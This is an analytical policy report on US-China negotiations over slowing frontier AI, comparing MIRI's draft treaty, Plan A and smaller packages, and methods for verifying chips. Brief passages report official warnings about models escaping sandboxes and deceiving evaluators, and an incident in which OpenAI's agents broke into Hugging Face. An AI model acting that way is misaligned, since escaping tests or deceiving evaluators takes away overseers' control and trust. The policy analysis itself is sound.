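Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". After Amodei published his slowdown plan in September, a foreign ministry spokesman described such warnings about China as fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook". The Korea Times reported both reactions in *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*.

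Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on global AI governance, appeared in November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan blames "certain countries" for repeatedly imposing export controls and for forming small clubs outside the United Nations. The essay argues that the resulting distrust makes it hard to cooperate on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessments.

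American officials have other suspicions about China. China says it cares more about applying AI in factories and services than about reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, doubts this. He thinks that China is behind because it lacks computing power and that its researchers know the risks well. Many in Washington also believe that earlier deals, such as China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama-era agreement on cyberattacks, turned out badly for American companies. They expect Beijing to plead that it is behind and ask for concessions.

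Two governments don't have to trust each other if each can check what the other does. But until checks on AI exist, distrust can prevent the technical work needed to design them.

Some analysts would protect the talks by separating them from trade. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes keeping export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the agenda. This would have prevented some of the trouble in Geneva. But Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to the computing power for frontier models. Chinese officials will probably keep asking the same thing. Separating the talks from trade is also harder because Bessent speaks for the United States on both AI and trade with China.

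McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, takes a tougher line in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which recommends combining targeted talks with maximum pressure. His approach is compatible with small agreements, as the Shenzhen meeting suggests, but it confirms Beijing's existing suspicions about larger ones. Washington could reduce those suspicions a little, without giving up any existing controls, by promising not to use what it learns in the safety talks to design new ones.

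### The fear of being fixed in second place

If the United States and China both froze AI development today, the United States would stay ahead, so a Chinese official could reasonably see a freeze as a promise to remain second. China's models trail by only a few months, but its companies have far fewer chips and much less money. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times in the spring that OpenAI was valued at nearly $800 billion, while leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies were worth about $20 billion. According to Remler, some heads of Chinese labs have said they may never catch their American competitors.

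Americans fear that a slowdown would let China overtake them. Lee thinks each government wants to prevent the other from establishing a "tech chokepoint" over it.

China might accept second place in frontier models if it thought another contest mattered more. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says Chinese leaders see several races, including manufacturing and humanoid robots, not just one to AGI. If so, they would lose little by accepting a limit on frontier training. But Chinese companies keep releasing models that compete near the frontier, and the government restricts its best researchers' travel, which suggests that China does care about its position in frontier AI.

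Whether countries would accept a limit also depends on its form. Under a fixed ceiling on training compute, the leading country would have to stop scaling up first. If the ceiling were 10^26 operations, the largest Chinese training runs could still grow fivefold. China should therefore find a ceiling easier to accept than a freeze, but American negotiators would see it as the kind of concession they regret having made before.

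Other countries worry about being third or lower. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries have 87% of large AI models, 86% of AI startups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. If the two leading countries agreed to freeze AI in its present state, they would also keep every other country in its current position. Qing Yuan recommends giving developing countries computing power, training and smaller AI systems. This might win their support for a deal, but it would not address the rivalry between the top two.

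### How grave the risk is

In 2024 the American and Chinese governments had very different fears about AI. According to Sullivan, Chinese officials found American talk of losing control "a bit abstract" and not very relevant to how China was using AI. In May 2026 he thought they were still less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming.

Chinese official statements have changed a good deal this year.

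- **July:** Xi said the world must ensure that AI is "always under human control". He also objected to countries that put their own security above that of others.
- **September 1:** China's internet regulator urged vigilance about frontier models that get around sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test them.
- **September 13:** Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI like that of Anthropic and OpenAI could find software flaws at scale and carry out complex attacks on China's infrastructure.
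- **By late September:** A national standards committee had published version 3.0 of its AI safety framework. It names models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of tests.
- **November 16:** Qing Yuan wrote in *Qiushi* that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could produce goals that humans did not intend and even threaten human survival.

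The *Qiushi* passage is brief, and most of the essay is about deepfakes, the gap between rich and poor countries, and the slowness of international negotiations. The essay proposes starting cooperation with climate warnings, public health, disaster relief and other less sensitive subjects, none of which would help much if a model escaped. Even so, a party journal is unlikely to print such a warning if the leadership objects to it. The journal's website ran a shorter version of the passage on November 27. Chinese officials can now raise the subject at home with less political risk.

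Change has been less even among Chinese researchers and companies. The number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety published each month rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, but only five of the ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release in the past year. Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke cites these figures from the research group Concordia AI in *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, published in The Korea Times.

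Trump said in Shenzhen that superintelligence was "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". In public statements, the two governments have nearly swapped positions since Geneva. Statements are weak evidence, though, and neither government has given up anything valuable because of the danger.

Shared evidence would probably help more than further speeches. The American and Chinese governments could run the same tests on the same open-weight model and compare results without revealing any secrets. They could also study real incidents. People in both countries paid attention when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but they knew about the attack only because Hugging Face disclosed it. For military AI, Liao says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. American and Chinese experts could write some together at almost no cost.

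### Different ways of regulating

Chinese AI law mostly applies when a company offers a service to the public. Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that some duties begin before launch and that regulators may inspect training data and algorithms. But no independent evaluator has a right to stay inside a lab while it trains a model. Under version 3.0 of the safety framework, developers should check safety during training, but this is only guidance.

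A model that a company uses privately for its own research may therefore fall largely outside the Chinese rules. Publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as offering a service either. This is a serious gap for any agreement to slow development, because a model can help build its successor without being offered to customers.

The United States is not much further along, since no law there requires the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes. So the two countries differ more in their proposals than in their current laws.

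Qing Yuan writes that governments worldwide do not recognize each other's standards for auditing algorithms or classifying risks, and that they have different rules for reporting software flaws. In 2026, according to the essay, flaws in widely used open-source models hurt companies in dozens of countries, and conflicting rules delayed the response. Qing Yuan would let each government choose what suits it rather than impose one country's system on everybody.

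The two countries could still agree on common rules and apply them through their own laws, as the nuclear suppliers do. But they would need shared definitions. If American officials count an agent's escape as an incident only when it damages something, and Chinese officials count every escape from a test, each will think the other is hiding things. Lawyers and diplomats can't write those definitions alone. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that both countries send technical experts along with senior officials, partly because of what happened in Geneva.

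### Opposition at home

Trump has attacked slowing down more strongly than any Chinese leader. On September 14 he called efforts to make his administration intervene part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. When he and Xi agreed on the incident channel later that month, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

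These remarks contain two objections. One is that China would get ahead, and the other is to international rules in principle. An agreement that slowed China equally, with reliable checks, would resolve the first, but no treaty can resolve the second. It is hard to know which matters more to him. He has accepted a dialogue, an alert channel and a statement about military AI, none of which restricts American companies.

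Opinion in Washington has moved somewhat. In May, Aalok Mehta of CSIS saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, but such talks are now official policy. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for pausing advanced AI development and banning superintelligence. She was responding to an essay in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, doubted that humans could keep control of a far more capable AI. A ban is unlikely soon because it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

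The Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections does not clearly make a deal more likely. The new chip restrictions came out soon afterward and encouraged people in Washington who want tougher measures against China.

Xi also has domestic constraints. According to The Straits Times, he wants stable relations with the United States before a party leadership congress in 2027. This favors modest agreements that he can present as respectful and equal, and probably makes him less willing to accept inspections or visible limits on Chinese technology. Chinese companies face financial pressure as well. Zhao notes that Zhipu and MiniMax have public shareholders, and that companies have a reason to release models faster when their funding depends on growth. But a company that is short of money may instead postpone a training run.

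Bessent can defend the Shenzhen understanding at home by saying that it has nothing to do with competition. He could not make that argument for a limit on training, so a president who wanted one would have to persuade Americans that China was giving up at least as much.

### How large a lead is enough

Many people in Washington share Amodei's wish to lengthen the American lead before slowing down. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked some of them how large a lead would be enough, and reports in ChinaTalk that nobody seemed to have a clear answer. Judging by the policies, the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

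A little arithmetic shows what is missing. Suppose the lead is G months and the government insists on keeping at least M months of it. If the rival carries on at full speed and gains nothing from the leader's slowdown, then the longest slowdown the leader can afford is

S = G − M.

Amodei puts the American lead at six to 12 months at most. If the government insists on keeping six months of that lead, it can slow down by zero to six months, and if it insists on keeping a year, it can't slow down at all. People argue a lot about the size of the lead (G) and try to increase it, but hardly anyone says how much of it the government should keep (M).

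Anthropic expects better controls to give the United States a lead of at most 24 months. With that lead, the United States could slow down by one year and still be a year ahead. A two-year slowdown, the longer of the delays Amodei suggests, would use up the whole lead. That would work only if China slowed down too, or if Amodei, who calls a Chinese lead a grave danger, would accept parity.

If the rival also slows by R months, the formula becomes S = G − M + R. If both slow equally, the lead stays the same however long the slowdown lasts. An agreement could therefore make M much less important, though a government would still want some margin in case the other side cheated.

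Qian thinks the lack of a number is largely psychological. American models have stayed ahead on general benchmarks, but people keep finding other reasons to think China is about to win. She goes through several of them, including these three:

| Supposed Chinese advantage | Qian's reply |
|---|---|
| Talented researchers are returning from the United States | Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025 |
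| China generates about twice as much electricity | Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and power cannot replace the advanced chips and memory it lacks |
| Surveillance and a closed internet provide more data | Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and raw data is hard to turn into the specialized data that post-training needs |

She adds that post-training is becoming more important. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training will grow from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026.

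These replies are fairly convincing for a slowdown of several months. They are weaker for a pause of several years, because China could build chip factories in that time to use its electricity, and its power supply may then become an advantage. Researchers might also move to wherever the work continues.

A fixed number would have drawbacks too. If AI speeds up research, a six-month lead next year may mean a much larger difference in ability than it did last year. Beijing might also hide its progress if it knew that a certain lead would make the United States slow down. The American government could deal with some of this by setting separate margins for cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI research, and reviewing them every few months. It need not publish all of them. But if it never sets any, Qian's worry is justified, because "get ahead first" will remain a reason not to slow down, however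 large the lead.

### Settling for transparency

Several analysts would aim for much less than a treaty. Thorbecke wants each government to see what the other fears about AI and how it is responding, so that neither uses suspicion as an excuse for recklessness. She opposes a package deal that trades tariffs or chips for safety promises. MacCarthy and Schonander similarly propose a modest exchange of technical practices that would require no negotiation. Zhao thinks the most practical subjects are incident notification, uncontrollable agents, and misuse by criminals and other non-state groups.

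According to Thorbecke, Chinese and Western groups have held a dozen informal meetings since 2023, some with officials who attended in a private capacity. These meetings do not commit governments to anything, but they let specialists find out which questions the other side takes seriously.

An exchange of information avoids these obstacles because it does not lock any country into second place, need the Senate's approval or require Trump to accept foreign regulation. It might also be enough to start a slowdown in the case that Roussel and colleagues call Trust, where each country races only because it is unsure of the other. It won't stop a country that would prefer to race even against a careful rival.

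Sharing information may also lead a government to speed up, if it learns that its rival is further ahead than it thought or has weak safeguards. And if AI is already accelerating its own development, several years of exchanges may take too long. Supporters of a treaty therefore have good reason to object to transparency as the final aim, but there is no serious alternative as a first step because neither government currently supports anything stronger.

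Whether the talks produce results will depend on the subjects chosen. Joint work on climate warnings, which Qing Yuan recommends, may improve relations but would teach neither government anything about the other's frontier labs. The incident channel is a better place to start. Before the December summit, officials could draw up a short list of events to report, such as an AI agent breaking into systems in the other country, set a deadline for reporting them, and hold a practice call.

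## Choosing the terms of an agreement

Neither the US nor the Chinese government supports a limit on frontier AI development, so the detailed plans for one come from outside government. These plans differ on what to limit, who must join, what members receive, and what happens to countries that stay out or cheat.

### What to limit

| What the agreement limits | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | It is a number, and a large run needs thousands of chips | Developers get more ability from the same compute each year |
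| Research | Slowing research slows those gains | It is hard to define, and some of it needs only a few chips |
| Release of weights | It prevents a loss that nobody can reverse | It does not slow a lab that keeps its model private |
| Uses | It leaves most users alone | It works only where a host can watch what people do |

Arms control usually limits what the parties can count. The test ban of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, and a 1974 treaty then capped them at 150 kilotons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, cites both treaties in its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so the draft limits compute instead.

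A compute limit gets weaker with time. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in about 2.7 years a run of 10^24 FLOP would match the ability of today's largest Chinese runs, which use 20 times as much compute (2×10^25 FLOP). MIRI would restrict research as well, mainly for this reason.

A drafter can also choose between a fixed limit and a rising one. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks halting AI and later resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. He finds pacing more promising but says nobody knows what it would mean in practice. One difficulty with pacing is that the parties have to agree again each time the limit rises, whereas a fixed limit needs only one agreement.

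### Who must join and what they get

MIRI's drafters estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if China paused too. The two countries could therefore start a pause by themselves, but would need others to join fairly soon.

Two countries can negotiate faster than 100, but the other countries will object to rules they did not write. MIRI accepts this trade-off in its draft treaty, which has an Executive Council that consists at first of the United States and China, each with a veto. Taiwan needs its own arrangement, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and could hardly sign a treaty alongside China. The draft would copy the way Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

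Members of MIRI's treaty may own large numbers of AI chips and buy more from each other, while outsiders may not. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would also give smaller countries data centers on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth they produce. The two leaders give up less by excluding other countries than by sharing with them. But a country that joined only to avoid being cut off would have little reason to help enforce the rules.

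### The MIRI draft

The November 2025 draft would stop progress toward superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. It sorts training runs by size.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No restriction |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers submit code and data, use only approved methods, and need consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
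| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The ban begins at one-twentieth the size of the largest Chinese training runs, so both countries would have to scale back. The drafters compare this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which navies scrapped warships they already had.

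The treaty also requires any chip cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Owners keep their chips and may continue to run existing models. Sixteen H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10^24. The treaty gives countries 120 days to gather these clusters, but according to its appendix, the search for the smallest ones is expected to last up to two years.

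The research rules are the most unusual part. They cover methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, training spread across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to forbid, and members could not fund, teach or publish what it forbade. The drafters concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but argue that one invention can undo a compute limit. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

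In the United States, a ban on publishing such research would probably face a free-speech lawsuit like the one Daniel Bernstein brought over encryption. The draft's closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats some information as secret even if a private person thought of it. The drafters acknowledge that nobody has settled whether the Constitution allows that.

MIRI expects governments to agree to all this in stages. MIRI's *Summary* describes a path that begins with two governments jointly promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, while each starts tracking its own country's chips. They then open secure channels, tell each other about their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only after those steps. MIRI thinks a crisis or a near miss could speed this up.

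The draft treaty was meant to take effect before AI could do much of the work of AI research. Once such models exist, the drafters say, governments must control how people use them as well as how developers train new ones, which would be more invasive. Amodei believes that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026. If he is right, the treaty already needs controls that its drafters hoped to avoid.

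### Outsiders and cheats

Under MIRI's treaty, members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines that make them. Members would also need authorization to sell non-members any other chip made with 28-nanometer technology or better, which includes the processors in most modern phones and laptops. Non-members could still rent monitored AI chips inside member countries, though the drafters would consider ending that too.

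A milder treaty could leave outsiders alone and rely on their being far behind. This would create less hostility, but the treaty would last only until one of them caught up. Plan A would pay outsiders to join, which costs more but gives them something to lose.

Under the draft, a member suspected of a violation by another member has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Executive Council can then demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence, a member may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes. These actions can target members, countries that never joined and countries that have left.

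The draft tries to prevent abuse. Except in emergencies, a country must try sanctions and other peaceful measures before it uses force. It must publish its reasons, name its targets, say what would make it stop, and keep harm to civilians as low as practical. It may not annex territory or use the treaty as an excuse to overthrow a government. The Executive Council reviews each action afterward.

However, the council acts by consensus, so if the United States bombed a data center on weak evidence, a ruling against it would seem to need American agreement. China would have the same protection, but small countries would not. The Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed to solve a similar problem by removing the veto over punishment. MIRI keeps the veto, probably because neither power would sign without it.

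The risk of war is harder to reduce. Members promise not to treat a measured strike as a provocation, but it is hard to believe that Beijing or Washington would keep that promise after missiles hit its territory. The drafters reply that countries already carry out such attacks without permission, citing Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that written rules strengthen deterrence by making the threat clearer, and make misuse easier to recognize. This is a reasonable answer when the target is a weak country, but the clause could still turn a disagreement about evidence into a war between two nuclear powers.

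Critics also worry about what governments would do at home with the power to monitor computing and track researchers. The drafters think the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. That comparison will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. The draft says safeguards against domestic abuse are probably possible but leaves most of them for others to write.

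### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, the scenario that contains Plan A, in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group accepts that people can't stop superintelligence but believes they can delay it until the world is ready. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without a deal.

- **2029:** The United States and China agree to regulate AI together.
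- **Early 2030s:** Companies keep building better models under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and the same rate.
- **2035:** Both countries pause when models reach about the level of the best human experts. They use those models to work on how to make stronger ones safe.
- **2040:** Development toward superintelligence resumes.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the deal works. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find about 98.5% of existing ones, and move them into data centers that each side can audit. The models stay there too, and nobody has to assume that the models are trustworthy, because guards search visitors for storage devices and the connections are so slow that copying the weights out would take decades.

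Plan A permits much more progress than MIRI's treaty. One reason is that Plan A expects any deal to decay and aims to use the time before it does. It also seeks the benefits of progress, including cures for diseases and very fast economic growth.

To discourage cheating, the plan would let each country destroy the other's AI compute, but a country that did so would lose its own. This arrangement, named Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, resembles the sabotage threats in *Superintelligence Strategy*, except that here both sides build the threat into the deal.

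The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company discovers how to make models learn on the job. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents argue by telephone until Xi gives way. According to the essay, governments would be unlikely to give a rival a switch over their economies without rules on when the rival may use it. A country that depended less on chips might press the switch to gain an advantage. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, but the evidence that an AI project had become dangerous might be the divided opinion of a panel of experts.

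One of Plan A's creators replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose. The creator said that open research and case-by-case bargaining would still be much better than the status quo, and that the team would welcome a better procedure. That defends the plan as an improvement but doesn't explain why a cautious government would sign it. MIRI's draft handles deadlock better because its limits stay in place unless both countries agree to change them. Plan A could adopt the same rule for its ceiling.

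The other main concern in the essay is surveillance. Plan A would cap fully private use, where the company keeps no record of a conversation, at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. That is about 0.5% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and a tiny fraction of the compute projected for later in the scenario. The plan would also ban new advanced open-weight models, so people could not avoid the monitoring by running one at home.

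The same creator answered that the plan would still work with much more private use and without the ban on open weights, and that most alternatives would lead to worse surveillance. Allowing more private use seems sensible, but dropping the ban is hard to reconcile with the plan's safety case, which depends on keeping the strongest models in guarded buildings. A separate reply, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, mocks Silicon Valley's habit of treating ordinary regulation as world dictatorship. This is a fair response to people who object to a register of chips, but it does not address who may read the conversations.

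A third criticism, made in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, is that a race after the deal broke down would be much faster and more dangerous than one today. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled race is 99% likely to kill everyone would see little added risk in this, but someone who puts the danger at 10% and expects a shortage of compute to keep progress gradual would think the plan could make things much worse. The threat to destroy compute is supposed to prevent such a race, so the switches would have to work when the deal collapsed.

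### Throttling in exchange for pacing

Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The United States should therefore, in their view, be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to obtain a deal that binds both countries. They had argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that China's progress made collaboration the rational choice for Washington.

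Unlike the lasting chip controls that Amodei wants, a conditional threat gives China a reason to slow down, because Washington would lift the pressure in return.

How well this works depends on what the United States threatens to restrict. It could slow China's AI industry by cutting off chips, rented compute and access to American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. By that estimate, following saves China about seven months. The United States could take away only part of that advantage, since Chinese researchers would still read American papers and hear about methods that work.

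Washington could instead threaten trade in general. That would hurt more than the narrower threat but be less believable, because Washington has already backed down once over rare earths. The American AI boom also depends on many data center components from China, as Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV. A trade war might therefore slow AI in both countries without any of the safety work that is supposed to make a slowdown useful.

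Beijing must also believe that Washington would lift the pressure. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicts that Congress will add export controls to the annual defense bill, and a president generally can't cancel a law in return for a concession. Congress could help by letting the president suspend the controls if China joined an agreement with reliable checks.

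If mutual pacing slowed both countries equally, China would stay second for as long as the deal lasted. To satisfy Goldstein and Salib's premise, the terms would have to let China catch up, for instance through a common ceiling like Plan A's. American negotiators would then be using their leverage to give up their country's lead, which might be a good trade but would be very hard to defend in Congress.

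### A modest package

A much smaller agreement could combine shared testing practices, incident notification and common rules on releasing model weights, none of which limits how fast a company may develop AI.

Testing is the easiest place to begin. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, July 2026) proposed starting with information about risks and how to assess them. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) similarly suggested a shared way to define urgent safety concerns. Joint tests of a published model would show each government whether the other's results were reliable.

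After the parties settle what the September incident channel covers, they could add MIRI's idea that each side give notice before a very large training run. The notice would reveal a little of each side's plans without stopping either from going ahead.

A rule on publishing model weights would reduce danger the most. Each government would forbid its companies from publishing the weights of any model that passed an agreed level of ability to help make biological weapons. Testers would first try to remove the model's safeguards, since users will try to do the same. The level should be fixed, unlike those in DeepSeek's policy, which change depending on its competitors. MIRI, whose final aim is far more restrictive, also lists joint American and Chinese standards for open weights among the steps to take now.

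China could enforce such a rule through the export licenses it has already drafted, as long as it did not approve open-source models automatically. The United States may be slower than China on this subject, because it would probably need a new law, and that law might not survive a challenge in court.

Sharing test results would benefit both the United States and China commercially. MacCarthy describes the two countries as drifting toward bans on each other's models. Chinese authorities have told people to uninstall Anthropic's models, and American officials have considered restricting Chinese models, which companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use. Shared results would give each government a reason to restrict only a few dangerous models.

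Governments could sign this package and then do nothing more, and the package would not slow a lab that was losing control of a model on its own servers. But its steps would be useful even if nothing followed, and MIRI's path starts with similar ones.

### How the four compare

| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Throttling for pacing | Modest package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would China accept it? | Not now | Perhaps, if it feared falling far behind | Only if it expected real relief | Probably |
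| Would the United States? | Not now | Not under Trump | It might make the threat, but probably not slow down itself | Testing and notice, yes; the rule on weights is doubtful |
| Does it deal with published models? | Partly | Mostly future ones | No | Future ones only |
| Does it need access controls first? | No, but they help | No, but they help | Yes, or a believable threat of them | No |

MIRI's treaty offers China more than it may seem to. Members would normally be free to sell each other AI chips, so American controls on chip sales to China would largely end. China would also get an equal veto. In return, it would have to stop improving its own AI chips while they were still years behind Nvidia's. It could buy foreign chipmaking machines only with American consent, which would leave it dependent on foreign suppliers while the treaty lasted.

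Plan A assumes that China will see an enforced tie as better than losing. According to the critical essay, this is doubtful because China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else, and may not think that a few months' lag in AI models threatens it. The reply was that whichever country is behind has more reason to want a deal, so if China caught up, the United States might come to want one more than China does. That is plausible, but it also means that at any given time one of the two countries may not want a deal.

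American voters are more favorable than their president. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll from early October in which 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The poll does not show that voters would accept a Chinese inspector vetoing an American training run, which MIRI's treaty would allow.

None of the plans can recall published weights. MIRI's limits would still indirectly restrict the use of some of them, because the 16-chip limit applies to memory as well as speed. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, while Kimi K3 needs about 1,560, so nobody could hold the whole model in an unmonitored cluster without compressing it. Smaller models would fit, and people could train them further. Sixteen H100s would reach the limit of 10^23 FLOP for retraining an old model in about 73 days, which makes that limit the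 easiest to break in secret.

The larger plans all work better with access controls already in place. MIRI wants governments to start tracking chips now and to keep advanced chipmaking in a few countries. Plan A would build on existing export licensing, and Goldstein and Salib's bargain requires Washington to have something it can credibly withhold. Kokotajlo himself favors regulating AI in the United States first and then inviting China to match it, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of his podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez.

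## Checking that the parties comply

MIRI's treaty and Plan A would both fail if one side could train a large model in secret. Inspectors would therefore have to count the world's AI chips, find undeclared ones, determine what the declared ones are used for, and make sure banned research has stopped.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the work on chips into three problems: preventing anyone from acquiring new chips outside an agreement's control, detecting chips that are already outside it, and preventing "escape", meaning a violation at a monitored site. They compared eight published proposals and found more methods for preventing escape than for either of the other problems. Two of the proposals list no way to find hidden chips. This gap matters because Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail first at detecting hidden chips.

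### Counting chips

New chips are fairly easy to count because few companies make them. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data center, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, since a factory for frontier chips is too large and complex to build in secret. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants.

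*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 methods and rates each by how close it is to use. It rates a chip registry as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. Customs data, which can reveal smuggling, is available now.

A registry that opened tomorrow would miss about 20 million AI chips already sold. Inspectors would start from each government's own declaration of those chips, and outside estimates are too rough to check whether it is accurate. Epoch AI's figures and ChinaTalk's estimate of China's stock differ by about 800,000 H100-equivalents, so inspectors could not use them to detect a declaration that left out 100,000.

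Once a chip is on the register, location checks could help show where it is, though not what it is doing. A trusted server sends the chip a puzzle that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away, and replies to several servers narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Nvidia's location tool covers about 0.5% of the world's stock so far.

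### Finding undeclared chips

Satellites can find large data centers without the host country's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an automated classifier that recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed all the smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough to run about 10,000 H100s. A site of that size is recognizable because it needs cooling equipment that normally appears only on much larger buildings.

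The table combines their findings with a rough calculation of how long a hidden cluster would need for training runs of three sizes. The calculation assumes, as before, that an H100 performs 10^15 operations a second and that training uses 40% of that.

| Hidden H100s | What shows from outside | 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's limit) | 2×10^25 FLOP (largest Chinese runs) | 10^27 FLOP (loosest proposed limits) |
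|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 6 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | Unusual cooling for the building's size | 3 days | 2 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 19 months | 79 years |
| 100 | Something like a 12-meter shipping container | 10 months | 16 years | Centuries |

Whether anyone can check a limit depends largely on how strict it is. Inspectors enforcing a ceiling of 10^27 operations mainly need to find clusters of around 100,000 chips, while those enforcing MIRI's limit need to find 100 chips in a container. Checking also gets harder as training methods improve.

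Electricity records are also an ambiguous sign of AI computing. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, but it could come from a bitcoin mine or smelter, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 H100s.

All this assumes that nobody is hiding sites. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They acknowledge that their 10,000-chip threshold rests on a single public study and that intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, Plan A's assumption that governments would find about 98.5% of existing chips looks ambitious. Today, the remaining 1.5% would be 300,000 chips.

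### What declared chips are doing

The easiest rule to check at a known data center is a complete shutdown. Inspectors can cut the power at one point and watch that it stays off. It is harder to check a rule that lets companies keep serving customers but forbids them to train new models, because the same chips do both.

On-site inspection needs no new technology, and Ansari rates it as usable now. Inspectors can count the racks, look for undeclared cables and install tamper-proof cameras. But they can't see which calculation a chip is performing or monitor every machine in person.

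Sensors on the power supply can fill part of this gap. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used the electric current a chip drew to tell training from other work with 97% accuracy, but its classifier had to learn from examples of training. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead recorded the current of one Nvidia H200 while it did permitted work, then had a program flag anything that looked different.

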